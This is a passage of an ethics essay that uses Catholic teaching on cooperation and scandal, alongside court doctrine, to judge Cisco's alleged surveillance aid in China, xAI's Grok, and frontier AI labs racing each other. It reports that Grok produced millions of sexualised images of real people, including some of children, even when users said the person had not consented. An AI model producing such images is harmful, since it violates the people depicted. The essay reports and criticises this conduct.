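The decision was about who may sue and left open whether Cisco had done anything wrong. Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in dissent that Cisco did not dispute that international law forbids aiding and abetting torture. The U.S. Supreme Court had also declined in January to consider whether a helper must intend the crime or need only know about it, the question closest to the theologians' concerns.

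In *Complete Supreme Court victory for Cisco in landmark Alien Tort Statute case* (2026), Cisco's lawyers at Davis Polk called the ruling a decisive victory. David Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues who had joined a brief for the plaintiffs, objected to the ruling in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (2026).

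### What courts mean by aiding and abetting

In law, a person who helps someone else commit a wrong aids and abets it when the helper has a sufficiently guilty state of mind. Courts look at how much the help contributed and what the helper knew or wanted.

The Ninth Circuit reviewed the decisions of war crimes tribunals since 1945 and concluded that assistance, encouragement or moral support is enough if it has a substantial effect on the crime. Judges consider everything the helper did together, rather than testing each act separately. An innocent object can count as assistance. Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, gave rebels in Sierra Leone satellite phones and a guesthouse as well as weapons. The guesthouse was also used for peace negotiations, but the tribunal still counted it because the test was the help's "effect in fact".

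Oderberg instead starts from the kind of act, and on his account handing over a phone would be morally neutral. He would still demand a very strong reason for giving phones to an army that commits atrocities, so calling the act neutral makes less difference than it seems to.

American courts disagree about what state of mind makes a helper liable. The Ninth Circuit requires only knowledge. Its main example is a German businessman whose company sold Zyklon B, a pesticide, to the SS. A British tribunal convicted him and his deputy because they knew that the SS was using the gas to kill people. Another tribunal acquitted executives at a different company who had sold poison gas to the German security forces, because the evidence did not show that they knew its purpose.

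Two other federal appeals courts require the helper to act with the purpose of facilitating the crime, a phrase they take from the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. Its meaning is unclear. Some lawyers, including Scheffer, think a helper meets this standard if he intends to give the help and knows that the crime will follow in the ordinary course of events, which is hardly different from requiring only knowledge.

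The Ninth Circuit thought the allegations would probably meet the stricter test too, because Cisco "would not have obtained the lucrative contracts" without adapting its help to the campaign. Grisez judged Christine, the manager of the staffing agency, in a similar way. But the court reached its conclusion a little quickly. Cisco's contracts required software that found believers, but did not obviously require the police to torture anyone. A salesman might have hoped that the police would only question the people they found.

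Even with that hope, he would be cooperating formally. Police who hunt people down for their religion do wrong before they hurt anyone, and a company that promises to make the hunt succeed intends part of that wrong. The torture might still be a side effect that the company foresaw but did not want. Cisco would then need a reason to go ahead that was proportionate to the torture, and winning a contract isn't one.

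### Goods sold to all comers

The Supreme Court has been much more lenient with companies that offer the same thing to everybody. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. The group had used their sites to recruit and raise money, and the companies knew it was using them. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because almost anyone could open an account, the recommendation algorithms treated the group's videos like any others, and the companies had mostly failed to remove them.

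In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico argued that American gunmakers were aiding the traffickers who arm its drug cartels, because they kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. The Court, again unanimous, found that the gunmakers' failure to police dealers showed indifference but not participation in the dealers' crimes. Mexico also complained that some guns had Spanish names and decorations that appealed to cartel members. The Court answered that they might appeal just as much to law-abiding buyers.

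*Taamneh* drew on a 1983 case about a burglar who killed a man during a break-in. The burglar's live-in partner had kept his books and typed his letters for years, and a court held her liable for the killing, although she wasn't there. The judges considered how serious the wrong was, how much she helped and for how long, whether she was present, her relationship to him and what she knew. *Taamneh* added that more of one element can make up for less of another, so a helper who contributes a great deal may be liable with a less guilty state of mind. A manualist would recognize most of these factors, but they don't include the helper's reason for helping.

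Twitter and Smith & Wesson fare worse under the Catholic method than they did in the Supreme Court. Neither intended the wrongs, so both were at most material cooperators. But a gunmaker that knows a dealer supplies traffickers needs a serious reason to keep filling that dealer's orders, and profit is a weak one. Twitter had a better excuse for not searching hundreds of millions of accounts than it would have had for leaving up an account it had already identified as a terrorist's.

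### Made to order

If the allegations are true, Cisco treated the Chinese police differently from its other customers. Oderberg's way of counting significant causal steps helps explain why adapting a product can matter so much.

Police who buy an ordinary router still have to work out how Falun Gong believers behave online, write software that recognizes this behaviour, match it to names and addresses, and make an arrest. A library of Falun Gong signatures does the first two jobs for them, and a connected database does the third. Supplying these tools puts the company one or two steps from the arrest instead of several.

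Some adaptations do not bring a supplier any closer to a wrong. Translating a product's menus into Chinese makes it easier to use for any purpose. A log of every search an officer made, or a block on searching by religion, would make persecution harder. A supplier's closeness to a wrong is better measured by how much of the wrongdoer's remaining work it has done than by how much the custom engineering cost.

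Adapting a product can also remove its innocent uses, and the traditional authors in Fisher's account would not let a merchant sell a product that had none. A network switch has many innocent uses. A signature that recognizes Falun Gong emails only identifies who is sending them, so it has no innocent use if the police want that information only to persecute people. The same distinction applies between an AI company that sells general access to a model and one that tunes the model to flag the messages of a religious minority.

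The table classifies the alleged acts, supposing that the plaintiffs could have proved them.

| Alleged act | Kind of cooperation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising the system as a tool for the *douzheng* | Formal | Cisco offered the campaign's success as a reason to buy |
| Writing and updating Falun Gong signatures | Formal | They work only if they find believers |
| Teaching Office 610 agents to use them | Formal | The office existed to persecute Falun Gong |
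| Connecting and maintaining the police databases | Proximate material; formal where engineers designed them around believers' profiles | Police also used the system against ordinary crime |
| Building the video surveillance network | Proximate material | Cameras serve many purposes, but police used them to identify believers at protests |
| Supplying standard chips and routers | Remote material | Other people had to turn them into a tool for persecution |

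These judgements are about the company. An engineer in San Jose who tested the network without knowing about the signatures would be a material cooperator at most, but the colleague who wrote them could hardly claim not to know whom they were for.

The long-term support deserves more attention than the original sale. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin grade complicity partly by how frequent and reversible the contribution is. Cisco could not take back a chip it had shipped, but it could have stopped sending new signatures at any time. Each update was another decision to help, made after the company had received more warnings. Shareholders proposed resolutions about human rights abuses in seven years between 2002 and 2010, and the State Department had reported the detention and torture of believers every year since 1999.

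### Where law and theology part

Both a judge and a confessor would start with what Cisco intended. In a court that requires purpose, a company that knew about the torture but was indifferent to it would probably not be liable. A confessor would find that such a company was not a formal cooperator, and would then ask whether it had a good enough reason to help.

Courts and the theologians also differ over trivial help. Courts ignore it, but the theologians consider it wrong if the helper intends the wrong. A clerk who photocopies Cisco's brochures because he wants the police to catch believers is a formal cooperator, though no court would hold him liable.

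Courts also consider how much the help affected the crime, which is slightly different from how close it was. A financier's money can have a substantial effect even after passing through many hands, while a guard who opens the last door may contribute very little. The manualists would be harder on the guard, but judges would probably be harder on the financier. Oderberg might agree with the judges if the crime could not have happened without the money, because he also considers how necessary the help is.

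Oderberg complains that the criminal law of complicity concentrates on intentional help and neglects people who help without wanting to. That is true of courts that require purpose, but not of the Ninth Circuit and the tribunals it followed, which condemn helpers who only knew. Their test is stricter than his about a helper's reasons. Suppose a technician knows that some officers use the police network to find believers, but keeps it running because it also handles emergency calls. If his help has a substantial effect, his reason does not matter under the knowledge test unless it amounts to a recognized defence such as duress. The Catholic method might excuse him for keeping the network running, but not for updating the signatures, because emergency calls do not need them.

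The knowledge test is probably the better rule for courts, because a company can always invent a respectable reason for what it did, but the theologians' question is more useful to a technician deciding what to do.

### Another vendor would have built it

Cisco was probably replaceable. The Party had approached several Western companies, and according to Sherman, the Associated Press found that American companies had largely designed and built China's surveillance state.

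Under the test that the Ninth Circuit applied, Cisco could not have defended itself by arguing that a rival would have helped if it had refused. The judges asked what Cisco's help had contributed to the abuses, not what a rival's would have. They did consider the help more significant because China lacked equivalent tools of its own. By the same reasoning, the availability of other willing companies might make Cisco's contribution look smaller, but it would not change what Cisco actually contributed. If their availability were a complete defence, every bidder could point to the others, and nobody would be liable for a system that one of them had built.

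In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), the legal philosopher John Gardner tries to explain why this excuse fails. He argues that accomplices always make some causal difference through what the principal does. If someone lends a burglar tools and the burglar uses them, the lender has contributed to the burglary, even if the burglar could have got in without them. If the burglar leaves the tools in the car, the lender has only tried to contribute.

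Gardner then considers an arms dealer who says that somebody else would sell the weapons if he didn't. Gardner concedes that the total amount of arms dealing may be the same either way. But the dealer has to justify his own sales in a way that he would not have to justify a rival's. Gardner thinks that preventing worse sales by a rival could justify the dealer's sales, but only if he sells in order to prevent them.

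Gardner's point about whose sales they are does not by itself answer the dealer, who accepts that he has to justify his sales and thinks he has done so by showing that refusing would change nothing. The point about motive is stronger, although a consequentialist will object that a sale that prevents a worse one is the better choice whatever the dealer's motive. But most dealers claim only that their sales make no difference, which is much weaker than claiming that their sales do some good.

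George could meet Gardner's condition by taking the weapons job to keep out the keener chemist. It is hard to imagine Cisco meeting it. A company that had taken the contract to protect believers from a more efficient rival would have built a system that missed many of them, and would not have advertised how much of their material the system could find.

Courts also have a practical reason to reject the excuse, because the fear of being sued can make each company's refusal more likely to prevent harm. Suppose three companies could build the system, the police need only one of them, and the system would add 100 units of harm. One company's refusal prevents this harm only if the other two also refuse. If each of the others has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that both will is 4 per cent, so the refusal prevents 4 units of expected harm. If fear of being sued raises each chance to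 70 per cent, the refusal prevents 49 units. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two rivals decide independently.

If a court accepted the excuse that another company would have done the work, it would help make the excuse true, because companies that need not fear liability are more likely to step in when another refuses. This supports the *Mishneh LaMelekh*'s position that another lawbreaker's availability is no excuse. The argument is weaker where the likely substitute is outside the law's reach, as a Chinese company would be once it had the skills. Even then, if all the Western companies had refused, they would have delayed the system until a Chinese company learned to build it.

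Lawsuits under the Alien Tort Statute were never a strong deterrent. Barrett noted that few plaintiffs had won at trial, although some had obtained multimillion-dollar settlements. Since June 2026, a company in Cisco's position has faced less legal risk from foreign victims in American courts, and a competitor that turns down the work can be a little more certain that another company will take it.

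## Grok's sexualised images and the question of scandal

According to the plaintiffs, the Chinese police had decided to hunt for Falun Gong believers before they approached Cisco. By contrast, many of the people who used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised pictures around New Year 2026 had probably not planned to do so a week earlier. There may have been hundreds of thousands of these users. Theologians use "scandal" to mean leading others into wrongdoing. Both cooperation and scandal apply to Grok, but scandal explains more of what happened.

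### How the pictures spread

Users of X, Musk's social network, can mention Grok's account in a reply and ask it to answer a question or alter a picture. According to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026), xAI gave every user tools to generate and edit images in December 2025. Anyone who saw a photograph on X could then type a short request underneath, and Grok would post the altered version publicly without needing the consent of the person pictured.

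xAI had already made Grok more permissive than its rivals. TechSpot dates its Spicy Mode, which produces adult content, to August 2025. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, says that most major developers block sexualised images to avoid non-consensual ones, and that xAI declined to. Jones cites Grok's published system prompt, the standing instructions that guide the model. In it xAI told Grok to "assume good intent" and not to take words such as "girl" as a sign that someone was under age. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. By the end of that year Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

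On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and another that combined a rocket with a woman's undressed body. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that began with them. On 6 January X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

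### Four counts

Four groups tried to measure how many of the images were sexualised. Conger and colleagues made an estimate for The New York Times. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample, and The Decoder reported its figures in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Bouchaud examined a collection for the research group AI Forensics in *Grok Unleashed* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a one-day count by the researcher Genevieve Oh.

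| Who counted | Period | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million in nine days |
| CCDH | 11 days from 29 December | 20,000 at random | Anyone in a sexual position or revealing clothes, including swimwear | 65%, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | 20,000, not exhaustive | Anyone in minimal clothing | 53% |
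| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Images from Grok's X account | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | About 6,700 an hour |

All four analyses either used AI models or other automatic tools for most of the sorting or did not publish enough detail to rule this out. Conger and colleagues checked a selection by hand, and Bouchaud checked 100 images. The shares differ mainly because the definitions do, and a bikini picture is not always abuse. CCDH did not look at the original photographs or the requests, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes, so it could not tell who had consented. But Bouchaud found that 97.5 per cent of replies mentioning Grok came from someone other than the author of the original post, and that 6 per cent of the images showed public figures. Most of the people shown were probably ordinary users.

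The estimates for children are less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Bouchaud found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing among 20,000. That rate would mean about 7,000 over CCDH's period, but most of Bouchaud's collection came from before the surge.

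### Restrictions, regulators and courts

X limited Grok's image requests to paying subscribers on 8 January and, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, restricted the feature again on 14 January. X said Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, Grok would also stop creating pictures of real people in underwear, but only where that is illegal. Neither restriction covered Grok's separate app and website, which still made sexual images in private.

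Explicit fakes of famous women were still on Grok's platform in June, months after the January announcements, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Reuters found that Grok would make sexualised images even when users told it the person had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

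Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January and by October was deciding whether X had broken the law. It can fine X up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue. The European Commission is still investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and that one report had rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item".

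On 2 December 2026 the European Union began applying a ban on AI systems that make such images. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported the next day that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification sites.

In July xAI sued a South Carolina man, accusing him of using Grok to make child abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, points out that the company was itself facing suits that argued it was responsible. Later that month Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*).

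Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November under consumer protection laws. Virginia claims that the companies misled the public about their safeguards, which may be easier to prove than responsibility for what users did. xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, says that such images are abhorrent, that it adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics", and that the authorities should prosecute the people who make the images.

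### Scandal given and scandal taken

In the *Summa Theologiae* (II-II, q. 43), Aquinas defines scandal as "something less rightly said or done that occasions spiritual downfall". A person may give scandal by "injunction, inducement or example", in the translation on Beliefnet's *Respect for the souls of others*. Aquinas chooses the word "occasion" because only a person's own will is enough to make him sin, so whoever tempts him provides an occasion rather than a cause. On this view, xAI is right that its users are guilty, but their guilt doesn't reduce its own.

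Aquinas distinguishes active from passive scandal. A person gives active scandal if he acts with the intention of leading another to sin, or if he does something that by its nature leads others to sin, even without intending it. Active scandal can occur even if nobody sins as a result. Passive scandal is the other person's fall into sin. It can occur without active scandal, when a badly disposed person uses a good act as an excuse to sin.

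Aquinas uses "less rightly" for acts that are sinful in themselves and for some that only look wrong. His example is someone who eats in a pagan temple with no thought of worship. The meal does him no harm, but another person may see it and go back to worshipping idols.

The Catechism of the Catholic Church, its official summary of doctrine, extends the idea to institutions. Paragraph 2284 calls a person who gives scandal "his neighbor's tempter", and paragraph 2285 treats scandal as graver when that person has authority or those who follow are weak. Paragraph 2286 adds laws, fashion and opinion as sources of scandal, and includes business leaders who make rules that encourage fraud among those guilty of it. Under paragraph 2287, anyone who uses power in a way that leads others to do wrong is responsible for the evil he has "directly or indirectly encouraged".

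These paragraphs apply well to a social network. X decides what a reply can do, who sees it and what it costs, and its users tend to assume that whatever it offers is permitted. A company like this can therefore lead people into wrongdoing without addressing them directly.

On an account based on cooperation, much of what xAI did would still be wrong. If an illustrator drew a sexualised picture of a customer's neighbour on request, most people would say he had done wrong himself. Grok's part was similar, except that a machine did the drawing. But this account starts with a user who has already decided what he wants, so it leaves out the user who saw a stranger's picture altered, saw other people laughing, and tried it himself.

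Aquinas treats scandal as a sin against charity towards the person who is tempted, so the woman in the photograph is hardly part of the analysis, much as the girl in the 1679 case was missing from the debate about the servant. xAI's obligations to the woman are a matter of justice, and a full judgement must cover both scandal and justice.

### Three choices

Leaving out a block on sexualising real people was serious negligence. *Scandal in Canon Law* (Daly, 2026) treats failing to do what one should as equivalent to doing what is forbidden, so a developer can be at fault for a missing safeguard even though the gap does not by itself invite anyone to do wrong. xAI had a duty to add the block because apps for undressing people were already notorious and other developers had blocked such requests. X announced a block two weeks after the surge began, so blocking these requests was evidently possible.

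xAI could answer that filters also refuse artists and swimwear shops. That is a fair reason for letting Grok write freely, but a weak one for letting strangers edit each other's photographs in public. Nothing shows that xAI wanted the abuse at this stage. Its scandal was probably unintended, and its fault was like that of Microsoft's headquarters, which could have found out what it was hosting.

Advertising a permissive mode was worse, because it was an inducement. Catholics think pornography is wrong in itself, so for them Spicy Mode was active scandal whatever happened next. Other people may see nothing wrong with sexual pictures of invented adults, and they can fairly say that xAI was not advertising the abuse of real people. But xAI had marketed Grok as a tool that would answer "spicy questions" other systems refused, so a customer could easily conclude that the company did not take limits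 seriously.

Musk's bikini picture resembles the meal in the temple. He could consent to a joke about himself, but he owned the network, and many people then made similar pictures of others without their consent. The picture with the woman's body is harder to defend. Vergnolle links to a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. If they are right, he used other people's wrongdoing as a means to his own end, which Fisher and Grisez would call formal cooperation as well as scandal.

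Continuing after the harm was known was the worst of the three. AI Forensics published its findings on 5 January. At Oh's rate of 6,700 images an hour, Grok would have produced about 160,000 more each day. X waited until 8 January and then restricted the feature to paying users, which Jones argues "simply made that generation profitable". Aquinas holds that even unintended scandal is gravely sinful if someone cares so little about his neighbour's good that he will not give up what he wants to do for its sake. X could have switched image editing off while it repaired the fault, even if three days might be a reasonable time for the repair.

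By mid-January, cooperation is again the better description of xAI's part. A subscriber who asked for a sexualised image knew what he was doing, and xAI knew that subscribers were asking. Its help was as close as help can be, and a subscription fee is a poor reason for giving it. X deserves some credit for its later restrictions, since by late January Grok's account was mostly ignoring requests to put people in bikinis. xAI has much less excuse for leaving Grok's app and website open to such requests.

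Not everyone at xAI deserves the same judgement. Two or three people on a safety team could not have stopped Grok from producing sexualised images, but they had a better reason to stay than colleagues who were promoting Spicy Mode.

### The tools that already existed

A defender of xAI could make the replacement argument that Grok made no difference, because similar tools were easy to find and abusers would have used one of those instead. Conger and colleagues cite research on Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for faking images of real people, which hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, argues that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok, and quotes a post that invites readers to see a neighbour without clothes.

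This assumes that a fixed number of people will commit the wrong and that a supplier affects only which tool they use. Scandal is possible only if that number can grow. The evidence from Grok suggests that it grew a great deal, for at least three reasons.

Grok was easier to use than the older sites, which people had to look for, because it was available in the replies under a photograph. Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, said that earlier tools never had Grok's "distribution, ease of use or the integration into a large platform". In nine days, Grok posted about 40 times as many sexualised images of women as Mr. Deepfakes had videos at its peak. The comparison is rough, because a video takes far more work to make and the forum's total leaves out anything people made in private.

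It was also free until 8 January. Charging for it significantly reduced the number of images, so many people who would make such a picture for free would not pay to do so. Some of them may have moved to the app or another site, in which case abuse fell by less than the public count did. Paying also leaves a record of who asked, which may have deterred people as much as the price did.

Social acceptance probably mattered most, since Grok was apparently as easy and cheap to use just before Musk's posts as just after them. If the share of sexualised images was the same in both periods, the earlier rate accounts for only about 7 per cent of the later total. Image editing was new and would have spread to some extent anyway, and news coverage must have attracted people too. But even if half of the increase would have happened without Musk's example and the public replies that followed, the other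 half amounts to about 2 million images of all kinds. Glover's spirals can also run in this direction, with each public picture making the next seem more normal.

These are counts of images, and one person can make many. Bouchaud's 20,000 images came from 8,500 users, or about 2.4 each. At that rate, 1.8 million images would have come from about 770,000 people. The real number is probably lower, because an incomplete collection misses some of each user's requests. It is still hard to believe that so many people would otherwise have looked for a specialist site.

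Suppose that 1,000 people misuse a new tool and that 200 of them would have found another if it did not exist. The replacement argument applies only to those 200. The other 800 are the expected increase in the number of people who misuse such tools, and a consequentialist should count them just as a theologian does.

A better version of the argument is that another large company would soon have released something equally easy and free. That might have happened, but most major developers had chosen to block such images, and few of them also owned a social network. But once one company has made a practice seem normal, the next can more truthfully say that people will do it anyway. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, already calls the episode "the new normal".

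Aquinas considered a similar excuse, that nobody is to blame for scandals because Jesus says in Matthew's gospel that they must come. He replies that they must come only in the sense that a doctor might say a man with a bad diet must fall ill, meaning that he will unless he changes it. In the same verse Jesus condemns the person through whom the scandal comes, so the certainty that somebody will cause scandal doesn't excuse whoever does.

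### Tools that anyone can abuse

People have used cameras, photo editors and telephones to humiliate others too. If it is wrong to lead people into wrongdoing, it may also seem wrong to sell any of these things.

Aquinas answers that a person who acts rightly gives no scandal, whatever others make of his act. The maker of an ordinary photo editor sells something useful, does not advertise it for abuse, and has no practical way to see what each customer does with it. If a customer uses it to fake a picture of a colleague, his own bad will leads him to sin. This is passive scandal without active scandal, so the maker is not at fault.

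A blameless person may still owe something to people who might be led astray. Aquinas distinguishes people who stumble through weakness or ignorance from those who stumble through malice. One should sometimes give up a possession or a plan for the sake of the weak, or at least explain oneself first, but one need not give up anything for the malicious, because good people would then be at the mercy of the bad. A teenager who copies what everyone on X seems to be doing is closer to the weak, and a warning or a refusal might stop him. A determined abuser will probably find another tool, and people like him are no reason to take photo editors off the market.

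A maker that can refuse a malicious user's requests still has a reason to do so, because Aquinas's exception for malice concerns what we owe the tempted person, and we also owe something to the woman in the picture. Grok received every request and carried it out on xAI's computers, so xAI could refuse in a way that a camera maker cannot.

The objection still shows that "less rightly" needs an outside standard, since the definition of scandal does not specify how many precautions a developer needs to take. The new European ban works similarly. As Kitson (2026) explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, providers may not offer a system in the EU unless it has adequate safeguards against creating such material, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. This spares general tools with reasonable protections, though regulators will have to decide what is adequate.

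Image models that people can download and run at home are harder to judge, because their makers never see the requests. Suppose a developer takes care over a general model's training data, tests how easily it undresses people, and then releases it. Under Aquinas's test, the developer is probably blameless if someone later removes the model's protections, but not if the developer advertised it as uncensored.

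## Building frontier AI because others will

Anthropic explains why it exists with the same replacement argument that George's older colleague used to fill a single laboratory post. In *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants its models to have, Anthropic accepts that AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history and calls building it anyway "a calculated bet". It reasons that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the lead to developers who care less about safety.

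This argument combines a prediction that others will build powerful AI with a claim that Anthropic will build it more safely. The older chemist said much the same about George and his rival. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further than the chemist. He thinks a careful company can make its rivals more careful too, because they can copy the safety techniques it publishes and they compete with it for staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

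If Amodei is right, comparing Anthropic with its likely replacement understates the good it does. But he admits that a company in the lead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, replies that Anthropic is drawing others into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even Anthropic's practices are badly inadequate. Amodei also concedes that a company can improve its rivals' practices without leading them, though less strongly. That weakens the case for being first, even if it leaves a case for being near the front.

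OpenAI gave a similar reason in its 2018 charter, saying it had to be at the cutting edge to influence how AI affects society because advocacy alone would not be enough. But it worried about a late race that left no time for precautions. If another careful project that shared its values came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". People who left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, and in late 2026 the two companies were still competing.

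### What the companies promise if others race

Anthropic's first safety policy, published in 2023, committed the company to stop training more dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. One executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

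Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, describes a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists some of the unilateral promises, such as keeping at least its present protections against the use of its models to make chemical or biological weapons.

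The two lists differ a good deal for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer at that threshold make a strong argument that even the most powerful states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security projects, detailed logs of its own AI development and tests of its models' behaviour. The difference now matters in practice because, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress.

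In an appendix, Anthropic commits to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safety measures, it will match or exceed those measures and delay as necessary. Neither commitment covers a close race with one careless rival, which is the case the replacement argument is about. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but whether to do so is left to its own judgement.

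Critics and defenders disagree about how much changed in February. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite, answers that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. Both can be right. An escape clause makes the change less of a broken promise, but people who were reassured by the old pledge no longer have that reassurance.

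OpenAI made a similar exception in April 2025, saying it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the danger. It also promised to stay more protective than the competitor. The exception dealt with a careless rival, whereas in 2018 OpenAI had asked what it should do if a careful one got ahead. OpenAI tightened its rules after several incidents with its own models. In "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026), it says it now requires evidence-based safety arguments and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

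### Whose wrong it would be

If Anthropic sells Claude to the Pentagon and the Pentagon misuses it, the Pentagon is the wrongdoer and Anthropic is at most a cooperator. But training a new model is Anthropic's own act, and nobody can be a cooperator in their own act. If the training is reckless, Anthropic is the principal, and its engineers, investors and cloud suppliers are the cooperators.

A principal can't normally defend himself by saying that someone else would have done the same thing. A young man who robs an old man is a robber even if his friend would have done it. Recklessness is harder to judge because it means taking a serious risk with other people's safety without a good enough reason, so it depends on what the reason is. An ambulance driver who goes through a red light is reckless if the ambulance is empty, but perhaps not if a patient is dying in the back. Anthropic can cite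 a greater danger from someone else as its reason.

This is a more legitimate use of the replacement argument than the robber's. But it needs evidence for both the prediction and the comparison, and it fails if the act is of a kind that no reason can justify. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who advises the Vatican on AI, comes close to saying that the act is of that kind. In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, he calls the prospect of building uncontrollable systems morally unacceptable. He wants no superintelligence without clear public consent and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. He also objects to the prediction, urging scientists to break "the spell of technological inevitability", but he doesn't discuss what a careful developer should do if the prediction is true.

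### Three jobs at an AI company

Suppose a company is training models faster than anyone can make them safe, and that this is reckless. A capabilities researcher, who works out how to make the next model more powerful, is closely involved in the wrong. If she runs the training herself, she arguably takes part in the reckless act, which makes her cooperation immediate, and on Oderberg's account no reason excuses immediate cooperation in a grave wrong. If she designs a better method that others use, her cooperation is mediate, because she doesn't take part in the act itself, but it is still highly proximate.

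Whether she cooperates formally is less clear. Unlike George, who would have had to aim at a deadlier poison, she aims at a more useful model, and probably nobody at the company wants the danger. But she does cooperate formally if she adopts the plan to go ahead before the safeguards are ready, for instance by arguing for an earlier launch to beat a competitor.

The usual arguments for taking such a job are that the models will do a great deal of good, that someone less careful would take it, and that people inside a company can change it. The first can be a serious reason for mediate help. The second has the same weakness as in MacAskill's oil engineer case, where a less able substitute might have slowed the company down. The third has some evidence, since employees got Google to change course in 2018. Anthropic's policy also helps staff act, because at least 200 employees see the full version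 of its risk reports and anyone may report a breach anonymously.

A safety researcher at an AI company has the best claim to be doing good, because her purpose is to reduce the danger and she may need the company's models to do it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose racing in *Against racing to AGI*, but they set out the argument that research on weak models may not carry over to strong ones, and that powerful models can help with the research.

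But her work may also make the company more likely to release a model. Suppose that a new model has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster if released, and that she can cut this to 4 per cent. Without her work, there is a 30 per cent chance that the company would be too worried to release it, so the overall risk is 70 per cent of 5 per cent, or 3.5 per cent. With her work, the company is certain to release the model, and the risk is 4 per cent. She has made the model safer but slightly increased the overall risk. Her work would reduce that risk if the chance of the company holding back were below 20 per cent, or if a rival would otherwise release something equally risky.

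These numbers are invented, but the distinction behind them is useful. A researcher who finds and reports a flaw need not intend the launch, while one whose task is to get a model past its safety review may intend it. If the launch is still reckless, Watt would probably judge the second researcher as she judges the man who advises a criminal to shoot at the legs.

A recruiter is several steps from any training run and may know little about it, but one who finds twenty capabilities researchers may contribute more than any one of them. Like the manager who signed the contract for Project Maven, he also gives scandal if the work he persuades people to do is wrong. A recruiter who hires only for the safety team is in much the same position as its members, and so is one who tells candidates honestly what worries people about the company.

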